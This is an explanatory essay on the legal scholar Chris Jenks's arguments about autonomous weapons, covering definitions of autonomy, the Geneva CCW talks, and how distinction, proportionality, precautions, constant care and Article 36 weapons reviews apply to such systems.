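# Chris Jenks on autonomous weapons and the law of war

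## Chris Jenks, autonomous weapons and the rules that apply to them

Chris Jenks is an American law professor and former Army lawyer who writes about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Jenks holds that the law of war already governs these weapons and that the danger to civilians depends on where a weapon operates and what it shoots at. He considers a general ban a mistake, and said in *Skynet is already here*, a 2013 interview from Southern Methodist University in Dallas, "I am not advocating their use, but I object to an outright ban." However, in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, Jenks (2016) proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons whose main purpose is to kill people.

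States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Pressure for a ban comes largely from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began in 2013. Heller (2023) counts more than 200 civil society organisations among its supporters.

### Career and writings

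Jenks served twenty years in the US Army, first as an infantry officer and later as a judge advocate, a military lawyer, and finished as chief of the Army's international law branch. In 2015 Jenks researched autonomous weapons at Melbourne Law School on a Fulbright grant. On 12 April 2016 Jenks addressed the CCW's third informal meeting of experts. The programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a panel on a working definition, covering "critical functions", "autonomy" and "predictability".

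In 2017 and 2018 Jenks took leave from SMU to work as special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel. According to *Chris Jenks*, a biography from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Jenks also served twice in those years on the US delegation to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the formal body that succeeded the informal meetings. The papers that the United States submitted to that group state the government's position and are not evidence of Jenks' personal views. Jenks later worked at the State Department. By autumn 2024 Jenks was Senior Law of War Advisor to the Army's legal corps, according to Texas Tech University's *Chris Jenks*.

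Most of Jenks's publicly available writing on autonomous weapons dates from 2016 to 2018. *False Rubicons* criticises the Campaign's case. *The Distraction of Full Autonomy*, a book chapter from the same year, contains the argument about definitions. In *The Gathering Swarm* (2017), Jenks traces the development of defensive and offensive systems and explains why an outright ban is unlikely. His shorter pieces include two 2016 reports on the Geneva talks, an encyclopaedia entry, and a 2018 blog post with the legal scholar Rain Liivoja. SMU's *Chris Jenks* also lists a co-written 2022 study on classifying autonomous systems, which was then available only to US government agencies.

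### Four sets of rules

No treaty specifically prohibits or comprehensively regulates autonomous weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes. The CCW's review conference of November 2026 did not change that. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the instrument's legal status remains unsettled. In the meantime, the law that covers every weapon applies to autonomous weapons too. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies the parts of that law that matter most here.

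| Rules | What they ask | Of whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. | The parties to the conflict and the people who fight for them | In every attack |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Do not attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. | Those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack | Before the attack, and again if the facts change |
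| Precautions (Article 57) | Verify targets, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Take constant care to spare civilians. | Those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack; for constant care, the armed forces generally | Before and during an attack; for constant care, in all military operations |
| Legal review (Article 36) | Determine whether use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. | The state | While it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon |

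The United States has signed the Protocol but is not a party to it. It accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It also reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Every duty in the table falls on a state or on people. At the 2016 meeting, Brazil's delegation observed that the Protocol seems to concern actions by human beings and questioned its relevance to machines, according to Wareham (2016) in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's record of the week. Anyone who thinks existing law is adequate therefore has to identify the human decision the rules apply to. With an autonomous weapon, that decision comes earlier than usual, when engineers set the target criteria, a commander chooses where and when to deploy the weapon, and someone decides whether to switch it on.

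### Autonomy belongs to functions

Jenks defines autonomy in terms of individual tasks. In the 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, he and Liivoja define machine autonomy as a machine's capacity to carry out tasks or functions without real-time input or direction from a human operator. They accept that this definition is broad and includes some systems that others would call merely automated or automatic.

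Their example is a drone that could take off, navigate, refuel, gather intelligence and land on its own, but carries a missile that a person aims and fires by remote control. The drone is highly autonomous in flight, but it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense at issue in the Geneva talks, because a human still picks the target and launches the attack. A remotely flown aircraft whose weapon found and struck targets unaided would qualify.

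Autonomy is therefore not binary. The slides of an undated Jenks talk, *Human Placebos & The Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, make the same point and describe an "autonomous" system as a combination of human and machine abilities. *The Distraction of Full Autonomy* applies this idea to two popular ways of classifying weapons. One is based on whether a human is "in the loop" (must approve each attack), "on the loop" (supervises and can intervene) or "out of the loop". The other sorts machines into automatic, automated and autonomous, roughly by how complex they are. Jenks thinks both schemes have only minimal, descriptive value. A single label would be misleading for the drone, because its operator is in the loop when it fires a missile but out of the loop when it lands.

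The slides also distinguish autonomy from artificial intelligence. A gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed selects and engages targets without machine learning, while software that uses machine learning to sort surveillance images for an analyst doesn't select or engage targets.

Jenks settles on autonomy in the critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, which he puts more plainly as determining what to fire at and then firing. His definition follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 almost word for word. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, also saw a developing consensus that autonomy in these functions was the central concern. The focus has a legal basis too, because distinction, proportionality and most of the precautions govern attacks, and a machine carries out an attack by selecting and engaging a target. Autonomy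 in other functions is still subject to the law, since Jenks and Liivoja read the duty of constant care as applying to driverless supply trucks too.

The definition is more useful for classifying weapons than for judging how dangerous they are. It covers both a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts for fighters in a crowded town. Jenks addresses that difference separately, by considering where a weapon is used. According to the slides, autonomous weapons are likely to be developed first for settings where the risk of civilian harm is lowest, starting with water, then high altitude, then land.

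### Why Jenks calls full autonomy a distraction

Much of the Geneva debate has concerned "fully autonomous" weapons. Jenks told the 2016 panel that attempts to quantify levels of autonomy were "unhelpful". He asked what was worrying about a weapon besides its ability to select and engage targets, and whether it was that the machine could refuel itself, navigate, or diagnose and repair its own faults.

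Jenks makes the argument more fully in *CCW Review Conference*, which he wrote in December 2016 for Just Security, an American law and policy site. Fully autonomous weapons do not exist and may never exist. Nobody knows what full autonomy means, whether engineers can achieve it, or when. Discussion of such weapons can therefore continue indefinitely without addressing a real one. The discussion is also circular, because the objection to future weapons is that they select and engage targets by themselves, which some existing weapons already do. States that make, sell and use those existing weapons, including the United States and Russia, therefore have little reason to agree to more than further talks.

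Jenks also questions whether the CCW is the right forum for discussing self-refuelling. The CCW exists to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or that strike civilians indiscriminately, and self-refuelling has no evident effect on whom a weapon hits or how it injures them.

This argument is persuasive about refuelling and repair but weaker about adaptation, which several governments count as part of full autonomy. A weapon that changes its behaviour in the field in ways its makers did not foresee may choose targets differently from the weapon they tested, which directly affects whether it strikes civilians. Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist on the same panel, urged states to examine the degree of unpredictable risk. The critical-functions test identifies which weapons to examine for that risk but does not measure it.

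### Weapons in use since 1980

"LAWS aren't coming, they're here," Jenks wrote in the same Just Security piece, using the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. His evidence is that since 1980 roughly thirty countries have made or used weapons capable of selecting and engaging targets autonomously. The abstract for a University of Oxford talk, *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, instead says that more than thirty militaries employ such systems, and describes them as defensive and anti-materiel, meaning they target objects such as incoming missiles. The figure is best taken as an approximate number of countries with the capability, and does not show that thirty armies have let such weapons fire unsupervised in battle.

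Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on their ships, is the standard example. It entered service in 1980 as a last defence against anti-ship missiles, which can leave a crew only seconds to react. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic mode, its radar searches the sky and its computer compares each object's speed and course with preset criteria for a threat. If an object meets them, the gun tracks it, opens fire, corrects its aim by following both the target and its own shells, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The US Navy describes the whole process, from search to kill assessment, as autonomous. Sailors can stop the gun, but in this mode nobody has to approve the shot.

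By the critical-functions test, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon. So is Patriot, a land-based air-defence system that has mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft, when it operates in automatic mode. The ICRC also stated in 2014 that some weapons in use had autonomy in their critical functions, and a survey for the CCW by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, listed systems that select and engage targets without direct human involvement.

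Not every weapon that might count as autonomous is anti-materiel. South Korea and Israel have placed armed sentry systems along their borders, with sensors that detect approaching people. Accounts differ on whether these systems may fire without a person's approval, so they are weak evidence that armies already leave the killing of people to machines. But they show that the technology is not limited to targeting missiles and aircraft.

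### How sixteen states could say that none existed

Participants at the meeting where Jenks spoke generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Wareham names sixteen states that said so, including France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of these states had Phalanx or a similar system in service.

The United Kingdom said a fully autonomous weapon had to be able to understand a commander's "higher level intent" and decide for itself how to bring about the desired result. No shipboard gun comes close to that, and the British delegation said that "existing highly automated weapons" should stay out of the discussion. France described a system that moves without human help, adapts to an unpredictable environment and is itself not entirely predictable. Italy also required adaptation regardless of pre-programming. The Netherlands required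 that there be no human involvement or control, a condition Phalanx does not meet because a sailor has to turn it on.

Human Rights Watch (2016), a leading member of the Campaign, used a test between these and Jenks'. It covers weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". Whether Phalanx meets this test depends on whether a supervisor's power to stop the gun counts as meaningful control, and states have never agreed on what meaningful control requires.

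So the two sides could agree on everything a particular gun does and still disagree about whether autonomous weapons existed. The United States took both positions. Its directive counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and engage targets after activation, even if a human supervises it and can override it, but its diplomats joined those who said that *lethal autonomous weapons systems* were still in the future. Scholars split in the same way. Crootof, in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, defined the weapons by their capacity to select and engage targets independently and concluded, against what she called a nearly universal consensus, that they were already in use. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* found only "precursor systems and technology demonstrators".

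The choice of definition affects policy, which helps to explain why states held on to theirs. A threshold as high as Britain's would exclude every weapon now in service from any future treaty. With one as low as Jenks', a ban on autonomous weapons would cover ship defences that navies have relied on for decades, unless its drafters wrote in exceptions. India refused to offer a definition and called those proposed "self-serving", saying their proponents meant either to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. Jenks and the military lawyer Chris Ford reported in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that delegates argued less over how to define autonomy than over whether to define it. The meeting ended without a working definition, though Sayler observed in *More of the Same* that no state still seemed to confuse autonomous weapons with drones.

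## How distinction and proportionality apply to an autonomous weapon

For Jenks, whether an autonomous weapon is lawful to use depends mainly on where a commander sends it and what it attacks. In the 2013 interview with SMU, he said that the use of offensive systems would be a matter of degree, and that an anti-submarine weapon should cause less concern. Since there are "really no civilian submarines", he argued, the risk of civilian casualties would be far lower.

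The example works because identifying a submarine is almost enough to establish that it is a military objective. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I limits military objectives to objects that contribute effectively to military action by their "nature, location, purpose or use", and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An enemy submarine qualifies by its nature. A lorry or a school qualifies only if an army uses it, intends to use it, or needs the ground it stands on, and a weapon cannot tell any of that from its shape.

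There are exceptions even under water. UNIDIR's *Testing the Waters* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that any amateur can now buy a small, remotely operated submersible fairly cheaply. An attack on one would probably destroy the machine and kill nobody. More seriously, a weapon that attacks every submarine it detects could attack one that belongs to a country outside the war.

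For the same reason, Jenks forecasts in the undated slides that autonomous weapons will be used first on water, then at high altitude, then on land. His naval examples include Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship built to trail submarines. In *The Gathering Swarm*, Jenks wrote that wide use in direct combat was "a matter of when, not if".

The war in Ukraine casts some doubt on this order. Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024, according to Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* (2026). As of late August 2026, the United Nations and the ICRC had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). If the accounts from Ukraine are right, military need influenced which weapons came first more than civilian risk did. But Jenks' legal argument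 does not depend on the order. A drone above trenches in an area that civilians have fled may endanger fewer civilians than a naval weapon in a busy strait.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and an attack can be indiscriminate because of the attacker or because of the weapon. A soldier who fires an accurate rifle at random into a village uses a lawful weapon unlawfully. Other weapons are unlawful by nature, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective in any setting, or limit their effects as the Protocol requires. A common example is the balloon bombs that Japan released into the wind towards North America in 1944 and 1945, which their crews could not aim at anything more specific than the continent.

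Most autonomous weapons now in service are not like that. Some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, and may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that this limits where a commander may lawfully use such a weapon but does not make it unlawful everywhere. In open desert it might attack only tanks, while next to a building site the same weapon may be unacceptable. Chris Ford, the military lawyer who reported on the Geneva talks with Jenks, similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017) that autonomous weapons cannot be judged lawful or unlawful as a single category, because compliance depends on the system and how it is used.

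However, the test of being lawful somewhere is easy to meet. A weapon that is safe only in an empty sea would pass, and once it was in an arsenal, a commander could send it anywhere. In 2014 Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* objected on this ground to the idea of lawful use in "narrow circumstances". Some armed forces have little regard for the law, and others that usually obey it might be tempted to break it in desperate situations. Jenks' own prediction that these weapons will spread to direct combat makes the worry more plausible. Wood answers that people can use any weapon indiscriminately, and that the law deals with this by prohibiting such use. This fairly describes how the law treats artillery and bombs, but it does not show that autonomous weapons would be as easy to keep within limits.

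### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Jenks. Suppose a weapon hunts enemy warships and mistakes 2% of the civilian vessels it meets for targets. The expected number of attacks on civilian vessels is then 2% of the number it meets. The last column assumes the area also contains one enemy warship, which the weapon always finds and attacks.

| Civilian vessels in the area | Expected attacks on civilian vessels | Chance of at least one | Civilian share of all expected attacks |
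|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 80% |

The weapon and its software are identical in both rows. A mistake is unlikely in the quiet area, but in the busy one the commander should expect four attacks on civilian vessels for every one on a warship, and could hardly claim to be directing force at a military objective. The calculation may also understate the risk in busy areas, because it assumes that the error rate stays the same. Crowded shipping lanes contain more kinds of vessel and more confusing signals, so a rate that engineers measured in open water may be too low for a strait.

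Proportionality is a separate question, which even perfect recognition software would not settle. Suppose the weapon has correctly identified a warship. If nobody else is nearby, proportionality is no obstacle. If a ferry is alongside and the commander expects 12 of its passengers to die, the attack still satisfies distinction because its target is the warship, but the commander must decide whether 12 deaths would be excessive relative to the advantage of sinking that ship. They might not be if the ship is about to fire missiles at a port, and probably would be if it is an obsolete patrol boat awaiting repair.

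The law sets no numerical threshold for errors or for bystanders. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available when they decided, not on how the attack turned out. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom a Nuremberg tribunal acquitted over the devastation of northern Norway because of how the situation had appeared to him at the time. For an autonomous weapon, the relevant information would include its test results, the traffic in the area and how long it will keep searching. A commander who never asked about the ferries could not simply plead ignorance, because the rule also covers information the commander could reasonably have obtained.

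### Human error and machine error

Jenks answers those who doubt that machines can spare civilians by pointing out that people often fail to. In the SMU interview he complained that a ban would ignore "the problematic nature of human judgment and error". He thought it at least possible that machines would one day distinguish combatants from civilians more accurately than people do, and from farther away. He also repeated a remark by Ben Wittes of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that robots killed nobody in the Second World War, Rwanda or Cambodia. The remark is weaker than it sounds, because many of the killers in Rwanda and Cambodia knew that their victims were civilians. Better recognition would not have saved those people, and a government intent on massacre could set a machine to the same task.

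Honest mistakes are a better comparison. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending.

Machines have misidentified aircraft too. Jenks cites two aircraft, one American and one British, that American Patriot batteries shot down. Both incidents happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though Jenks places them in different Gulf wars. Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* recounts that on 23 March the system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, and the battery destroyed the jet and killed its crew of two. Soldiers launched the missile after the computer had classified the jet as a threat, so the accident was partly a case of people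 trusting a machine. On 2 April another Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Jenks' third example is a South African "robot cannon" that killed nine soldiers in an accident he dated to five years before the interview. It happened in October 2007, when an automated anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a training exercise. Accounts differ on whether a computer or a mechanical part failed. If the fault was mechanical, the gun did not misidentify anyone, and the case is weak evidence about distinction.

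Everyone killed in these three accidents served on the weapon's own side or an ally's, so none of the accidents shows a machine failing to spare civilians. The Patriot cases do suggest that identifying aircraft is not easy. Wood points out that military aircraft carry electronic tags to identify friend from foe, but such tags did not prevent the strikes on the Tornado and the F/A-18. The accidents also don't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. That comparison would require error rates for both against the same kinds of target in the same conditions, and Jenks gave none in the interview.

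### Telling civilians from fighters

The case against autonomous weapons is strongest where fighters wear no uniform. Human Rights Watch argued that distinction, which requires telling fighters from civilians, then depends on understanding a person's intentions. It said people can infer these from tone of voice or body language because they identify with other humans, but a robot could miss or misread the signs.

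The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spoke on the same panel as Jenks in 2016, gave a more fundamental reason for doubt. No military order covers every situation a soldier will meet, so soldiers fill the gaps with what armies call situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around them. According to Suchman's *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a machine's designers must specify beforehand which conditions call for which action. No such specification exists for civilians, because the Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and a programmer cannot turn that into a recognition algorithm.

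Part of this argument is out of date, because engineers now train recognition systems on examples instead of writing out definitions, and those systems are far better than they were in 2016. Suchman's point about testing has held up better. She took it from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the software plans for the American missile shield of the 1980s. Simulations can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the battlefield. Engineers need repeated trials in realistic conditions to show that, and an enemy will work hard to make the real conditions differ from those in the trials.

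Suchman set aside defensive weapons that respond to clear signals from an uncrewed device, such as an incoming missile. A submarine has a crew, so Jenks' example falls within her subject. But her main difficulty hardly arises there, because nobody has to work out which people aboard are civilians before deciding that an enemy submarine is a military objective. The two disagree much more sharply about a weapon that searches a town for individual fighters.

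Wood replies that the law requires less judgement about people's intentions than the critics suppose. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and machines can recognise raised hands, a white flag or a discarded rifle. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a weapon can hold its fire until someone does so, for example by pointing a gun at friendly troops. Wood concedes that some ways of taking part are much harder to detect, such as keeping lookout or directing mortar fire by mobile phone. A cautious program would treat those people as civilians. This would be legal, though the army would lose some advantage by letting some lawful targets go.

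Wounded soldiers are a harder case because the Protocol protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, even if the attacker does not recognise this. Wood answers that the standard depends on the attacker's position, since an infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear things that a pilot cannot. On its own, this would let an army reduce its duties by buying weapons with poor sensors. But Wood adds that poor sensors also reduce the number of missions on which a commander may use the weapon, though by how much is again a matter of judgement.

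Wood holds that machines can already identify an enemy uniform, citing a 2020 article by the legal scholar Elliot Winter that he also lists among his sources for the critics' objection. Identifying a uniform means matching clothing to a pattern, but it takes judgement to decide whether an armed man outside a farmhouse is guarding sheep or ammunition. Wood's rule of holding fire avoids that decision without giving the machine the ability to make it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further by challenging the assumption that compliance requires human understanding or compassion.

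### When a commander expects the machine to make mistakes

Wood also argues that a commander may sometimes use a weapon that will predictably shoot civilians by mistake. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians working inside, and assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms but would kill three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful. The commander would even have to choose it over the bomb, because the Protocol requires attackers to minimise civilian harm in choosing weapons.

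One objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone kills her because it has selected her as a target. Wood responds that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, and that a drone cannot itself attack anybody in the legal sense because it is not an agent.

Whether that argument is convincing depends on what counts as the attack. If the attack is the decision to send the drone into the building, the cleaner's death is incidental harm, and proportionality governs it. If each shot is an attack, the commander has knowingly used a weapon that will fire at civilians. The Protocol also says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, which is hard to reconcile with using software that cannot reliably tell a mop from a rifle. Wood himself calls one of the article's central claims controversial. The comparison also assumes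 that the bomb would be lawful, so it does not support using the drone where a bomb would be forbidden.

### When the facts change after launch

The timing of the decision matters even more for proportionality. Human Rights Watch doubted that a robot could ever match the human judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It added that the relevant decision comes at the time of attack, when no human is in the loop, rather than when the commander deploys the weapon.

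Suppose the warship in the worked example is alone when the commander launches the weapon, which then searches for six hours. By the time it strikes, the ferry has come alongside. The commander's judgement may have been reasonable at launch, but 12 people die and nobody has weighed their deaths against the military advantage of the strike. The problem is worse in attacks on people, because their status and protection can change rapidly before a strike, as ICRC (2026) warned. A soldier may surrender, or a civilian who was fighting may stop.

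In Wood's account, the commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage before launch. Wood argues that the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", that only people can act, and that after launch the weapon carries out a process, like a shell in flight. This keeps a person responsible for the result, but it does not protect the passengers on the ferry. The comparison with a shell also weakens as the search gets longer, because much more can change in six hours than in a one-minute flight. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks. A commander who limits the search to ten minutes and a small patch of empty sea can meaningfully estimate the harm, and it then matters much less whether the law places the decision at launch or at impact.

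Learning systems make even short missions harder to judge. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell writes that these systems are so complex that even the most advanced computer scientists cannot foresee what the weapons will decide. If so, a commander cannot estimate the harm either, and has no basis for a proportionality judgement. Wood replies that a weapon need only be predictable enough for the mission in hand, and that the less predictable it is, the fewer missions the law will permit. For a weapon as unpredictable as the ones O'Connell describes, the law might permit none. Their disagreement is mostly about fact, namely how closely real weapons match her description once engineers have tested them and commanders have restricted their targets, area and running time.

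## Precautions, constant care and the legal review of weapons

When commanders limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area and running time, they are applying Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, which sets out precautions for each stage of an attack. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the American law professor Jensen (2020) examines how most of these precautions apply to autonomous weapons. He mentions Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that can circle for up to nine hours over an area a person has chosen and attack the enemy radars it finds there.

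### Before launch

Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. For an ordinary air strike, they can check a particular building. They may not know in advance which radar a Harpy drone will hit, so they have to verify the type of signal it targets and the area it searches. They need to know that such signals come from enemy air defences and that no airport or merchant ship within range transmits anything similar.

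Jensen thinks this is less unusual than it sounds, because the person who releases a weapon has often not seen the target. He borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks in poor visibility and relies on the aircraft's computer and on the staff who approved the target. The Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duty covers those staff too. But the staff in Ekelhof's example had checked the actual target, while the Harpy's planners have checked only what a target should look like, and the rest depends on how well engineers have tested the drone.

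Planners must also choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. For an autonomous weapon, this covers most of the settings, including the search area, running time, target list and time of attack. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A person can do this for the Harpy by drawing the search area to leave out a radar beside a hospital. To choose for itself, the drone needs software that can compare the danger to civilians at each site.

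Jensen accepts that this comparison takes judgement, but he argues that Article 57(3) favours autonomous systems, partly because they can linger and gather more information. Gathering more information is a good reason to send a machine to look, but a weaker reason to let it decide to fire, because it could send what it finds to a person unless jamming cuts the link.

The commander must also weigh proportionality before launching, and must give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit it. The commander can tell people to keep away from radar sites but cannot say which site the Harpy will strike, or when. Attacks on air defences usually depend on surprise, so the exception would often apply.

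Jensen and the ICRC disagree about whether a person must do all of the analysis that Article 57 requires. According to the ICRC, the rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements that fit the context. Jensen answers that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. The article's wording makes his reading harder to defend, since machines do not obviously "plan or decide", and he relies on the same words to show that commanders stay responsible. One compromise would let a machine do part of the analysis, as the F-16's computer does, while a person decides whether its results are good enough for the particular attack.

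### After launch

The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, and Jensen accepts that the duty ends at launch for such weapons. But he says that every autonomous weapon must be able to break off an attack, whether the new information comes from outside or from its own sensors. This rule is stricter than the one for artillery, and the stricter rule makes sense for a drone that flies for nine hours.

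Engineers can give the weapon a radio link so an operator can call it off, or software that breaks off the attack, for example when a bus stops beside the radar. Jamming can cut the link, so someone has to decide before launch whether the weapon should then carry on, return or destroy itself. If the weapon has neither the link nor the software, the commander cannot change anything after launch.

The words "becomes apparent" may leave a loophole, because an army could escape the duty by not watching the area. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations, rules this out for such operations. Jensen, one of the experts who wrote it, reports that they concluded the duty of constant care requires "situational awareness at all times", and not only during preparation.

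### Constant care for machines that fire nothing

The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) applies "in the conduct of military operations". In their 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Jenks and Liivoja argue that this duty is a separate obligation and extends to autonomous functions unrelated to firing.

Jenks and Liivoja note that the first paragraph of Article 57 refers to military operations, while the rest of the article concerns attacks. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol takes military operations to include "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The paragraph is general, but the word "shall" makes it binding on the Protocol's parties. Jenks and Liivoja also cite a study group of the International Law Association, which called constant care an obligation of conduct, meaning that armed forces must work continuously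 and with due diligence to reduce the risk to civilians. On this view, a single accident does not prove a breach, but an army that kept using a machine after repeated accidents without finding out why they happened would probably breach the obligation.

Their example is a driverless resupply vehicle of the kind the British Army had helped to demonstrate. It attacks nobody, so the rules on attacks do not apply to it, but it may have to drive through a town. Constant care would require its designers and users to make sure it avoids hitting people and buildings. A supply drone should keep clear of civilian air traffic and not crash into civilian property when it loses contact with its operator. The phrase "with a view to combat" limits this duty, which covers carrying shells to a brigade at the front but probably not delivering furniture to a barracks at home.

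Jenks and Liivoja add that if driverless vehicles became less likely than remotely piloted ones to crash into civilians, the duty would arguably require states that have them to use them. Suppose an army's remotely piloted trucks injure one civilian every 50,000 kilometres and its driverless trucks one every 200,000. The army would need a reason to keep sending the remotely piloted trucks through towns. It might have one, for example, if the driverless trucks' figure came from a test track or if those trucks failed under jamming. Jenks and Liivoja leave open whether a state must also develop or buy safer machines.

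### How far the duty reaches

Some lawyers read Article 57(1) more narrowly. The article's title is "Precautions in attack", and a commenter on the post doubted whether its first paragraph does more than put distinction into practice during attacks. Jenks and Liivoja have the better argument on the wording, because the drafters wrote "attack" in the later paragraphs and could have done so in the first. Jensen also applies constant care to logistics. Still, a general duty of diligence is a weak basis for requiring an army to use a particular truck.

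The same reader expected states to accept only a duty to use the safest equipment they already own, which is close to what Jenks and Liivoja claim. Oddly, an army that buys driverless trucks would then take on a duty that another army can avoid by not buying any. A duty to buy them would remove this difference, but it would burden poor states most.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so Article 57(1) does not bind it as a treaty obligation. The ICRC's study of customary law lists constant care as a rule for every state, but Jenks and Liivoja do not rely on that and describe the duty as binding on the Protocol's parties. Their argument is therefore stronger for Britain, which is a party, than for the United States.

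Jenks and Liivoja also use the possible duty as a warning to the negotiators in Geneva. If the CCW's members adopt a protocol that restricts autonomy, it could forbid some autonomous functions while Additional Protocol I requires others. They do not want to add navigation to the CCW's agenda, but they think that negotiators who ignore constant care may create problems for states that belong to both treaties.

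Negotiators could avoid the clash over trucks by limiting the new protocol to selecting and attacking targets. A harder case would arise if an autonomous weapon proved safer for civilians than the alternatives, because the duty to minimise harm would then favour a weapon that the new protocol banned. However, Article 57 requires only *feasible* precautions, and a state could reasonably answer that a weapon it has promised not to use is not a feasible choice. The ban might then lead to more civilian deaths, but it would not put the state in breach of Additional Protocol I.

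### How a legal review works

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to examine a new weapon long before anyone plans an attack with it. Jenks has published little on these reviews. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) is a detailed guide to them.

Reviewers first decide whether they are dealing with a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A weapon includes its integral sensors and software. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender, a system that marks suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as potential targets, as a means of warfare even though people make the final decision. He excludes software that only navigates. A driverless supply truck therefore probably needs no Article 36 review, and an army that accepts Jenks and Liivoja's reading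 of constant care would have to check the truck's safety in some other way.

The reviewers then look for a rule that specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon. If they find none, they test it against general rules, such as the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. They also consider the state's other obligations, including those under human rights and environmental law.

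Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it accurately tells combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. Such a checklist would turn Jenks' general point about where a weapon operates into instructions for a particular machine. But if the army expects to fight with the vehicle in all weathers, the same test results count heavily against approval. The decision therefore depends largely on how the army, which usually wants the weapon, describes its plans.

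Each state decides who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official may do it, or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field would have the expertise to review complex AI. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review rather than rely on the seller's. The review starts when a state first studies a weapon, usually becomes more intensive during development, and includes a check before the weapon enters service.

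### When the software changes

Buchan thinks that a state must review a weapon again after a material change. Altering defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would count as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously, although Australia's official 2024 guide provides for review throughout an autonomous weapon's life.

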